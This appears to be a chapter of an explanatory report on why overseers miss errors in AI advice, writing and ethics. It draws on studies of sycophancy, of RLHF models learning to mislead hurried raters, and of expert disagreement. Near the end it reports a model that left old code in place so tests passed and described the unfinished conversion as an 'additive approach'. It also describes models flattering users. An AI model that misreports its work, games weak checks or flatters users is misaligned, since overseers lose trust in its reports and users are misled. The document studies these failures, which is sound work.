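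### What the person receiving the advice can tell

The approver seldom sees the result of the advice, and the person who received it may not be able to judge its quality either. Buyers can judge many products by using them, as a diner knows by the end of the meal whether the soup was good. But in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) drew attention to qualities that buyers can't assess even after normal use, such as whether a patient needed their appendix removed. Economists now call services like these credence goods, because the buyer has to take their quality on trust.

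Outcomes can make bad advice look good or good advice look bad. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, and that a toothache doesn't prove the dentist neglected the tooth at the last check-up. Similarly, a shop that pays for a loyalty scheme it didn't need may keep all its customers, and the owner will probably credit the scheme.

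Buyers can sometimes pay for more information. For example, a laboratory can examine an appendix after it is removed and report whether it was diseased. A business strategy usually leaves nothing comparable to test, and a second consultant can offer only another opinion.

People may also prefer advice that harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They selected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

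Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in all. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Some got a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and others got one that was less ready to agree. Those who talked to the more flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, which used invented conflicts, the effects on people's judgment were larger and the difference in quality ratings was again 9%.

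The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether their friendships survived. Some participants in the live conversations may have been in the right, since nobody heard the other side. Still, the results show that users can rate a model more highly while becoming less willing to make amends, so a developer who relies on those ratings would probably choose the more flattering model. Extreme flattery can provoke complaints, as it did with a version of GPT-4o in 2025, but a user who feels understood has nothing to complain about. The friend who never gets an apology might have reason to complain, but probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved.

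Medical advice has a clearer standard, because doctors can agree in advance on the right answer to an invented case. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some participants consulted chatbots from 2024, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. The people who consulted the same chatbots named one in only about a third of cases, no better than the other participants.

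An overseer who read only the chatbots' answers to full descriptions would have approved them, with good reason. Problems arose in conversation, when people left out symptoms or didn't use a correct suggestion. The researchers could detect this because they had the doctors' answers. At home, someone who gets poor advice and recovers anyway has no reason to look into it, and someone who gets worse may never learn what the chatbot would have said if given all the symptoms.

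### What the Kenyan trial could measure

The milk seller was one of 640 business owners in the experiment by Otis and colleagues. The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to receive the assistant through WhatsApp and gave the other 318 standard business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. They asked all the owners about sales and profits three times beforehand and four times afterwards.

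Average monthly profit among owners with the assistant rose 37%, from 19,010 to 25,987 Kenyan shillings. Otis and colleagues report that it also rose 28% among owners without the assistant, from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, and the full analysis found no significant average effect on business performance. Anyone who saw only the first group's figures would have called the assistant a success.

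Otis and colleagues had planned to check whether the average hid a difference between weaker and stronger businesses, and it did. According to the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made businesses that were doing poorly at the start perform nearly 10% worse, while it may have made stronger businesses perform over 15% better. The evidence for harm is firmer. If the assistant had no effect on weaker businesses, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The corresponding figure for the gain among stronger businesses is about 7%.

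The two groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different suggestions. Among owners of weaker businesses, about 51% of those with the assistant mentioned price cuts or advertising when describing recent changes, compared with 39% of those without it. Owners of stronger businesses more often found something that suited their situation, such as another source of power during blackouts or gaming accessories to rent out in an internet café. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, so it is less certain than the effect on profits.

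If it is right, a rater could not have predicted the harm by reading the answers. "Offer a discount" might be good advice for a shop with high margins and unsold stock, and bad advice for one that barely covers its costs. The overseer would need to know who would follow the suggestion, and how well. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise of their own to benefit from AI advice, so the weaker owners were also the least able to notice a bad suggestion.

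Small-business profits vary so much that even an effect of this size is hard to detect. In the group without the assistant, the standard deviation of monthly profit, a measure of its spread, was larger than the average. With a single measurement per business, detecting a 10% change would take about 1,850 businesses in each group, according to the version of the formula for averages. The researchers managed with far fewer by surveying each owner repeatedly, combining four measures of sales and profit, and adjusting for earlier performance. An owner with one business and no comparison group can keep good accounts but can't use these methods.

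The study also took a long time. The last survey was in November 2023, the working paper appeared three months later, and the journal version came out in 2026, long after developers had replaced GPT-4. The results are therefore poor evidence of how good AI advice is today. A company that waited for evidence of this quality before judging its AI adviser would no longer be using that adviser when the evidence arrived.

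### Do markets correct bad advisers?

An economist might reply that nobody needs to trace bad advice to whoever approved it, because companies that follow it earn less and grow more slowly than companies that follow good advice. Bad advisers would then eventually run out of clients, even if no client understood why.

Some businesses can correct bad decisions quickly. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomized experiments with generative AI at an online retailer, involving millions of users and products. The researchers could measure the effect on sales and check that customers did not return more products or give lower ratings. Suppose 2% of visitors normally buy a product and a bad AI-written description lowers this to 1.8%. By the formula above, about 73,000 visitors to each version are enough to detect the drop, and a large retailer may have that many in a day.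 The shop's software records every purchase, and the visitors who still see the old description provide the counterfactual.

Lending is slower but has some of the same advantages. A bank makes thousands of similar loans, keeps the information it had when it approved each one, and eventually finds out who repaid, though not whether the people it turned down would have. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgment for personal loans, making decisions fairer and faster.

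Results are also more informative when the adviser has written down a prediction that can be proved wrong. Anyone can check in July whether "Sales will rise 10% by June" was true, but an adviser can defend "This will strengthen the brand" indefinitely because it has no date or measure. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and it took about 15 years to establish that they were no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Competition between these highly educated, experienced people had not exposed the problem sooner. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments used precise questions that mostly resolved within a year, and they identified some people who were consistently more accurate than others.

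A company's major strategic decisions have few of these advantages. A company may make one large acquisition in five years, under conditions that never recur, and justify it with predictions too vague to be proved wrong. A terrible acquisition may cause the company to lose out to competitors, but the company could just as well survive because its main product sells well. Even if the company fails, the adviser who recommended the acquisition may still have a dozen other clients.

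Competition also exposes bad advice only when companies follow different advice. Suppose ten rival shops all cut prices on the same AI model's bad advice. They all earn less, but none loses customers to a better-advised rival, and the owners will probably blame a difficult year. Human consultants can spread a bad idea through an industry too, but a popular AI model can give the same advice to every competitor in the same week.

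The person who pays for advice is not always the one who suffers from it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking AI output becomes expensive when feedback is slow, and that companies can then profit from using it unchecked while other people bear much of the risk. Their argument is based on a theoretical model, not data on how companies behave, but it shows how market pressure can work against oversight. A company that pays for careful checking has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers can't see the difference.

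A single AI model may advise more businesses in a day than a consultant does in a lifetime, so its developer could in principle have enough cases to detect even a one-point drop in their success rate. But the developer would have to find out what happened to those businesses and compare them with similar ones that did not get the advice. Asking satisfied users whether their profits rose would not be enough, since profits in Kenya also rose among owners who never had the assistant. Much personal and ethical advice is harder still to evaluate, because people would first have to agree on which outcomes count as successes, whereas everyone agrees that higher profits are better.

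## How can an error be found in writing or ethics when experts disagree?

Suppose a woman asks an AI model whether to tell her dying father that the family business has failed. The model advises her to say nothing, and an overseer approves the advice. She keeps quiet, and her father dies a month later believing the business is doing well. Her brother thinks she was kind, but her sister thinks their father had a right to know. All three know what happened, so waiting won't settle their disagreement.

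Similarly, two editors can agree about what every sentence of a story means but disagree about whether the story is good. People can check the factual parts of such work. If the model had told the woman that the law required her silence, a lawyer could have corrected it, and a librarian can find out whether a quotation in an essay is invented. But once the facts are right, the main evidence about whether the advice was sound or the story good is other people's opinions.

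### Why disagreement protects a bad overseer

Suppose a company's rater approves or rejects work by tossing a coin, and an expert re-examines one of the verdicts. The expert will disagree half the time. If competent people disagree about programs in only 5% of cases, a disagreement is ten times as likely with the coin-tosser as with a competent rater, so the company should investigate. If competent people disagree about essays in 40% of cases, a disagreement is only 1.25 times as likely with the coin-tosser, and the rater can truthfully say that experts often differ.

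In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, measured how often expert committees disagree by having two committees independently review the same 882 submitted papers. One committee accepted 206 and the other 195, and they reached opposite decisions on 203, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same average rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. They agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Of the 401 acceptances, 203 were for papers the other committee rejected, so a committee that accepts a bad paper can expect to be contradicted about as often as committees normally are.

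Later events can help a little in finding errors. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, later compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers cited the papers. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, though, because researchers may cite a paper because it is fashionable or because it contains a mistake they want to correct.

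Philosophers disagree even about the general theories an overseer might use to decide which advice to approve. In a 2020 survey of nearly 1,800 philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (judging actions by duties and rules), 31% towards consequentialism (judging actions by results), and 37% towards virtue ethics (starting from good character). If the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley were to push a man off a footbridge into its path, 56% of the philosophers would not push him and 22% would.

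The philosophers surveyed agreed much more on some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances, while 13% thought it wasn't, and 75% opposed capital punishment. An overseer who disagreed with such majorities would stand out more than one who took an unusual view of the footbridge case. But the survey mainly covered philosophers who publish in English, and people with a similar education may agree because they learned the same assumptions.

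### Three raters who agree and are wrong

Suppose three raters each compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. One question is whether Marie Antoinette said "Let them eat cake". A short answer says she probably didn't, because there is no good evidence that she did. A longer answer says she did, and describes the bread shortage, the messenger and the queen's expression. All three raters choose the longer answer, but the short one is better, since Rousseau told the story about an unnamed princess when Marie Antoinette was still a child in Austria.

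In fact they choose the longer, more confident answer every time, which is right in only 30 of the 100 pairs. The table compares them with three raters who make independent mistakes and are each right 80% of the time.

| | Raters who prefer length and confidence | Independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which all three agree | 100% | 52% |
| Accuracy of each rater | 30% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 30% | 90% |

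A manager who could see only the first row would keep the wrong team. A fourth rater with the same preference would agree with the others, so hiring one wouldn't help. Here, someone could expose the problem by checking a history book. If the raters were comparing short stories or moral advice in the same way, there would be no such book to check, and their perfect agreement would look like evidence of a clear standard.

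How confident an answer sounds affects how people rate it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, then compared the errors that crowdworkers marked with those that experts marked. The crowdworkers missed factual errors more often when the answer was assertive. The raters' overall preferences also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Models have changed a lot since 2023, but the experiment was about how people read, and there is no obvious reason people would have stopped trusting a confident tone.

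Laughlin and Ellis described how one member with the right answer to a mathematical problem can often correct a group, because the others recognize the answer once they see it. But if a fourth rater in the example objected that a story was long-winded, the other three would probably dismiss the objection as an odd preference for short stories.

### What experts disagree about

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how researchers judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. For each proposal, four of the researchers independently gave a score from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

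Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards, while chance would give 50%, so discussion alone didn't bring the two pairs closer together. It did seem to help researchers who reported strong confidence in their judgments. Their agreement with the other pair rose from 59% to 68%, though they accounted for only about a fifth of the preferences.

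Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement. The last column of the table lists what might resolve each kind of disagreement.

| Why the researchers disagreed | Share | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One of them had misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question put to the model | 5% | Clearer instructions |
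| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Looking it up |
| They had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalize | 23% | An experiment, perhaps years later |
| They weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently | 21% | Possibly nothing |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

In at least a quarter of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the text or lacked a relevant fact. Anyone who saw only the scores could not have told whether a 2 came from someone who had misread the proposal or from someone who had understood it and thought it unimportant. Many errors in fuzzy work may be this ordinary, and they are easy to correct once the raters give their reasons.

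The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, plus an hour of discussion for every 15. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers would probably have misread less, but they might still have disagreed about what is important.

### Measuring a model against people who disagree

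To test AI models as judges, Baig and colleagues used only the clearest cases, which were pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

It is tempting to read 77% as the researchers' accuracy, but it only measures agreement. If there is a right choice in every pair, and two researchers each make it with probability *p* and err independently, they agree with probability

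*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An agreement rate of 77% fits researchers who are each right 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77, but it fits researchers who are each right 13% of the time equally well. Nobody thinks experienced researchers are that inaccurate, but the evidence for this has to come from something other than the agreement rate. If they share a bias, they could agree in 77% of cases at almost any level of accuracy.

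The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the confident researcher in 60% of the pairs. The others scored between about 41% and the high fifties, which is no better than random guessing, since guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance here, and nothing suggests that their other abilities helped them on this task. With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% is weak evidence that a model is worse than chance.

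A low score on such a test could also mean that the model is right and the researchers are wrong. If the researchers' labels are right in 80 of 100 pairs, a perfect judge would score 80%, while a judge who repeated all of the researchers' mistakes would score 100%. This is unlikely to explain a score near 50%, and Baig and colleagues found faults in the models' judgments that don't depend on the labels. When they swapped the order of two proposals, the models' estimates of each proposal's chance of winning changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question improved their scores by 17 points.

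Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. This is some evidence against Leike's guess that reasoning doesn't help models on the fuzzy tasks researchers have labels for, but Fable 5 was the only model that improved in both versions of the test.

METR has also begun using tasks of this kind. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The article also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on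 this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to the people who asked for it. A reader who saw only one of these results would think the models had either failed or nearly succeeded, depending on which one it was.

Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify. Scores on METR's programming tasks can keep rising as models improve, but when METR's staff score a task, a model whose designs are better than the staff can appreciate might get no credit for the difference.

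### Judging the argument instead of the conclusion

In the same update, models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Arguments can be scored even though philosophers disagree about who is right, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) build on this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, politics, AI safety and other subjects, and rated how well each critique worked.

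One of the texts claims to derive a moral obligation from plain facts, which David Hume famously thought impossible. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only describes a belief, so this critique is mistaken, though it sounds right. "Tom believes the Earth is flat" doesn't imply that the Earth is flat. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim, because if all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

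A philosopher who thinks Hume was wrong can accept both verdicts, so the error in the first critique is about as easy to demonstrate as many errors in mathematics. Claude Opus 4 nevertheless gave that critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. An overseer who relied on the model would have approved a bad argument, even though another person could have explained the flaw in a few sentences.

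The raters could give an objection partial credit. One text claimed that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, lets voters be honest without thinking tactically. The objection was that someone who likes two candidates almost equally may still gain by leaving one of them off the ballot. Four raters agreed that this was correct but addressed only part of the case for approval voting, and their overall scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.35.

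Cooper and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples may show more agreement than usual. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the case, and either could add a revised rating if the other had noticed something they had missed. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the models are ranked against Cooper's ratings alone. In the dataset, long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, and those by models are disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could therefore do well by recognizing the researchers' style without following the arguments. This problem is much like the one in the example of the three raters.

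METR (2026) used this dataset to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and the philosophical task in the November update was probably the same test. If so, "worse than people" means the models agreed less with the chosen human raters than other people did.

An overseer who assesses arguments one at a time can also miss bad moral advice. Every argument may be sound, but the model may have left out the strongest objection or given a minor consideration too much weight. Even if the arguments on both sides contain no mistakes, an overseer approving the advice to the dying man's daughter still has to decide whether the man's peace of mind outweighs his right to know.

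### When experts and ordinary readers differ

Writing has recognized experts, but most readers aren't among them. In a 2025 study of literary imitation by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, writers with graduate training in creative writing produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same from written instructions. Expert and lay readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. The experts strongly preferred the human writers' passages for both quality and faithfulness to the author's style, while lay readers' preferences were mixed.

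If a developer had asked only lay readers, it might have concluded that the models already wrote about as well as trained writers. Other people could check the experts' reason for their verdict, which was that the models' passages contained more clichés and other habits typical of AI writing. A reader may enjoy a phrase at first but will tire of it after seeing it 50 times. This kind of fault is especially easy to miss when an overseer judges one passage at a time, because no single passage shows how often the model repeats itself.

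The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The experts then preferred its passages to the human ones, by a wide margin for style and a narrower one for quality, and lay readers shifted in the same direction. So the experts had not simply been prejudiced against machines. Their writing programmes may still have partly shaped their tastes, and novelists don't write only for people with writing degrees. Someone who thinks a story is good if its intended readers enjoy it would ask the lay readers and find less wrong with ChatGPT's original passages.

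The best-known comparison of moral advice from an AI and an expert used only ordinary readers as judges. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4o answer letters from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

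The study is good evidence about how people perceive the advice, which matters for whether they will listen to a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about whether the advice was right. "Correct" here means that a reader thought so, and the readers had no more access to the right answer than anyone else. They also hadn't written the letters, so they didn't have to live with the results. If Appiah told a correspondent something true and unwelcome, readers who disliked it may have marked it down. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated flattering answers more highly even though those answers made them less willing to apologize.

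The ratings still have some value. Ordinary people have a lifetime's practice in telling considerate advice from callous advice, and if they had found GPT-4o's answers monstrous, that would have been a good reason not to use those answers. Philosophers might also have preferred GPT-4o, but about a third of them favour each of the main theories, so the result would depend a good deal on which philosophers the researchers asked.

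### Is there a fact to be wrong about?

Moral realists think the brother and sister of the woman who kept quiet disagree about a fact. On their view, some actions are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and her silence was either permissible or it wasn't. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. In the 2020 survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided about beauty and artistic merit, with 44% calling aesthetic value objective and 41% subjective.

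The most persuasive cases for realism are past verdicts that now seem terrible. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and many educated people long agreed with him. It is hard to believe that slavery became wrong only when opinion changed. Those who came to oppose it also thought they had recognized a wrong that was there all along, which is different from a change in taste.

J. L. Mackie gave two well-known arguments against moral realism in 1977. The first was that moral codes vary between societies, and he thought this was best explained by people approving of the way of life they grew up with, not by some societies perceiving moral facts more clearly than others. The second was that moral facts would be very strange, since merely knowing one would have to give a person a reason to act, and it is unclear how anyone could detect them. Realists reply that much moral disagreement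 comes from self-interest or from errors about ordinary facts, such as false beliefs about the abilities of enslaved people, and that nobody can see or touch a mathematical fact either. The comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to oversight, because nearly all mathematicians accept the same method of settling disputes.

If moral realism is true, an oversight failure in ethics is the same kind of error as one in mathematics. The overseer approved advice that was wrong, and the advice is still wrong even if every other overseer would have approved it. A society may later change its mind, as societies did about slavery, but the later verdict is also a human judgment, so it is not an independent check in the way that a program crash is.

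Some of an overseer's moral verdicts can be better than others even if anti-realism is true and there is no moral fact to get wrong. A. J. Ayer, for example, argued in 1936 that "stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling about stealing and is neither true nor false. Suppose an overseer believes that advice should never manipulate people, but approves an answer because it seems warm and helpful. On a second reading, the overseer notices that the answer works by making the user feel guilty. The approval failed by the overseer's own considered standards, meaning the standards they would hold if they had the relevant facts and enough time to think. An anti-realist can also call the approval a failure because it rested on a factual error, or because it broke a rule the overseer had agreed to apply.

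Realists and anti-realists can disagree about whether someone is mistaken when that person's own standards are bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing. He helps his friend Jim anyway and thinks himself wicked for it. Huck violates the standards he would state, but a realist can say that he did the right thing and that the standards were wrong. An anti-realist might say that Huck would have given up those standards if he had thought about them longer. But a well-informed overseer might reflect for years and still consistently approve advice that treats some group of people with contempt. A realist would say that this overseer is mistaken. On Ayer's view, the overseer has made no factual mistake, though an anti-realist can still condemn the approvals and replace the overseer.

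In a 1757 essay on taste, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men disagree about a barrel of wine. One says the wine is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume adds that the two men would have been equally good tasters if nobody had emptied the barrel, but their skill would have been harder to prove.

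A novel has no answer key, so Hume proposed relying on the shared verdict of critics who have practice, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. This is sensible advice for choosing overseers, but somebody has to decide which critics are free from prejudice, and people seldom notice a prejudice they share with the critics they are judging.

### Catching people in a contradiction

Even when the philosophy is unsettled, we can detect some cases where an overseer fails by its own standards. An overseer that prefers answer A when A comes first, and answer B when B comes first, can't be right both times, because the order has nothing to do with which answer is better. We can test a program that finds the median of a list in the same way, by reordering the list and checking that the result stays the same. The models in Baig and colleagues' study often failed the answer-order test by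 a wide margin.

Philosophers' answers can also depend on how a question is presented. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem in different orders, along with a choice between public health programmes described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The order and the wording both affected the philosophers' answers, about as much as they affected other academics' answers. Asking participants to wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among those who said they were experts on these questions or already had a stable opinion.

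An organisation can find some errors in ethical judgment by giving an overseer the same case twice, in different words or with the names and sexes of the people swapped. If the verdict changes and the overseer can't point to a difference that matters, at least one of the verdicts was wrong by the overseer's own standards, though the test doesn't identify which. An overseer with a consistent bias will pass the test. For example, the three raters who always chose the longer, more confident answer would still choose it if the order of the answers were reversed.

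## Does training teach models the mistakes their overseers miss?

The three raters who always chose the longer, more confident answer could do only limited harm while they judged finished work. But if a developer trains a model on their choices, the model will learn to write longer, more confident answers, even when it is wrong. Training therefore tends to shift a model's mistakes towards the ones its overseers miss.

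### How the missed errors take over

Suppose a batch of work contains 100 errors. Ninety are obvious, such as a total that doesn't add up, and the overseer catches 95% of these. Ten are subtle, such as a plausible but unsupported assumption, and the overseer catches 10% of these. On average, 4.5 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones get through. Subtle errors therefore rise from a tenth of the original errors to two-thirds (9/13.5) of those that remain.

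The filtering described so far would affect a careful person's work in the same way. Training with reinforcement learning adds a second effect by making the behaviour that the overseer approves more common.

Suppose that before training, 10% of a model's answers to a hard task are right, 80% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. The overseer approves every right answer, 5% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the subtly wrong ones. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After one round, the ratio of right to obviously wrong to subtly wrong answers is 10:4:9.

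| | Right | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 10% | 23% |
| After one round | 43.5% | 17.4% | 39.1% | 80% |
| After two rounds | 54.6% | 1.1% | 44.3% | 95% |

Training has made the model much more accurate, but it has also raised the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved (*a* in the earlier formula) from 13% to 40%. The overseer is exactly as careful as before but now approves 88% of the wrong answers, up from 14%.

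More training removes the subtle errors slowly, because the overseer rejects only one in ten. It takes 44 rounds to bring them below 1% of answers. If the overseer approved them as often as right answers, their share would never fall, and if the overseer approved them more often, they would eventually replace the right answers.

Real training is more complicated than this example. A model can't be rewarded for a mistake it never makes, and developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They can also improve the overseer once they know what it misses. If the subtle errors make programs crash, someone can write a test for them. If that test caught 95% of the subtle errors, only 5 of the original 100 errors would get through, instead of 13.5. But if the subtle errors are in strategic advice, developers may never learn that there is anything to test for.

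### An experiment with raters in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small language models. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a model to score well on an automatic prediction of what people would approve of.

One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. The researchers could tell whether each model was right. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the story questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests for its problem, an average of 34 per problem.

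For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, which are programs that predict human approval. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. They based this stand-in for human approval on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

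Then 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
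|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward learned from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all questions, people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely improved.

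The students took as much care with the trained model's programs as with the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% of the official tests for the original model's program.

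These overseers missed errors even though they were checking code. They could run the programs, but they tested them on only a few simple inputs, and the training had rewarded programs that worked on simple inputs. The official tests still exposed the errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the strength of the independent check matters more than the subject.

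### What a rerun found

Later work has weakened the evidence from the stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never saw the story, so they couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore earn more reward by being persuasive, but in most cases not by being right. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, though they hadn't mentioned it in their paper.

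Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general chatbot preferences, but supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. The original result is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a competent developer trains a model on a task like this.

However, they did not repeat the part with human raters. The retrained model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. In the worked example above, the model's accuracy and the overseer's miss rate both rose, so a rise in accuracy doesn't rule out the effect. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in products whose developers optimized for users' reactions.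 This is not surprising, because users can prefer flattery even when it makes them behave worse.

The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody in this dispute has rerun it. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were also cut short, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The result also depends on only ten students, and an increase in their errors as large as the one observed would arise by chance just under 5% of the time.

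The flaw in the story experiment may make it more relevant to advice. Judging an answer about a story without having the story is odd, but people rating business advice normally lack the facts that would settle the matter, because those facts aren't available yet. The comparison is loose, since a model giving business advice usually has more to go on than the first page or so of a story.

### One researcher's experience

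In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes working with much stronger models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its tasks could run side by side and be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it replied that it hadn't.

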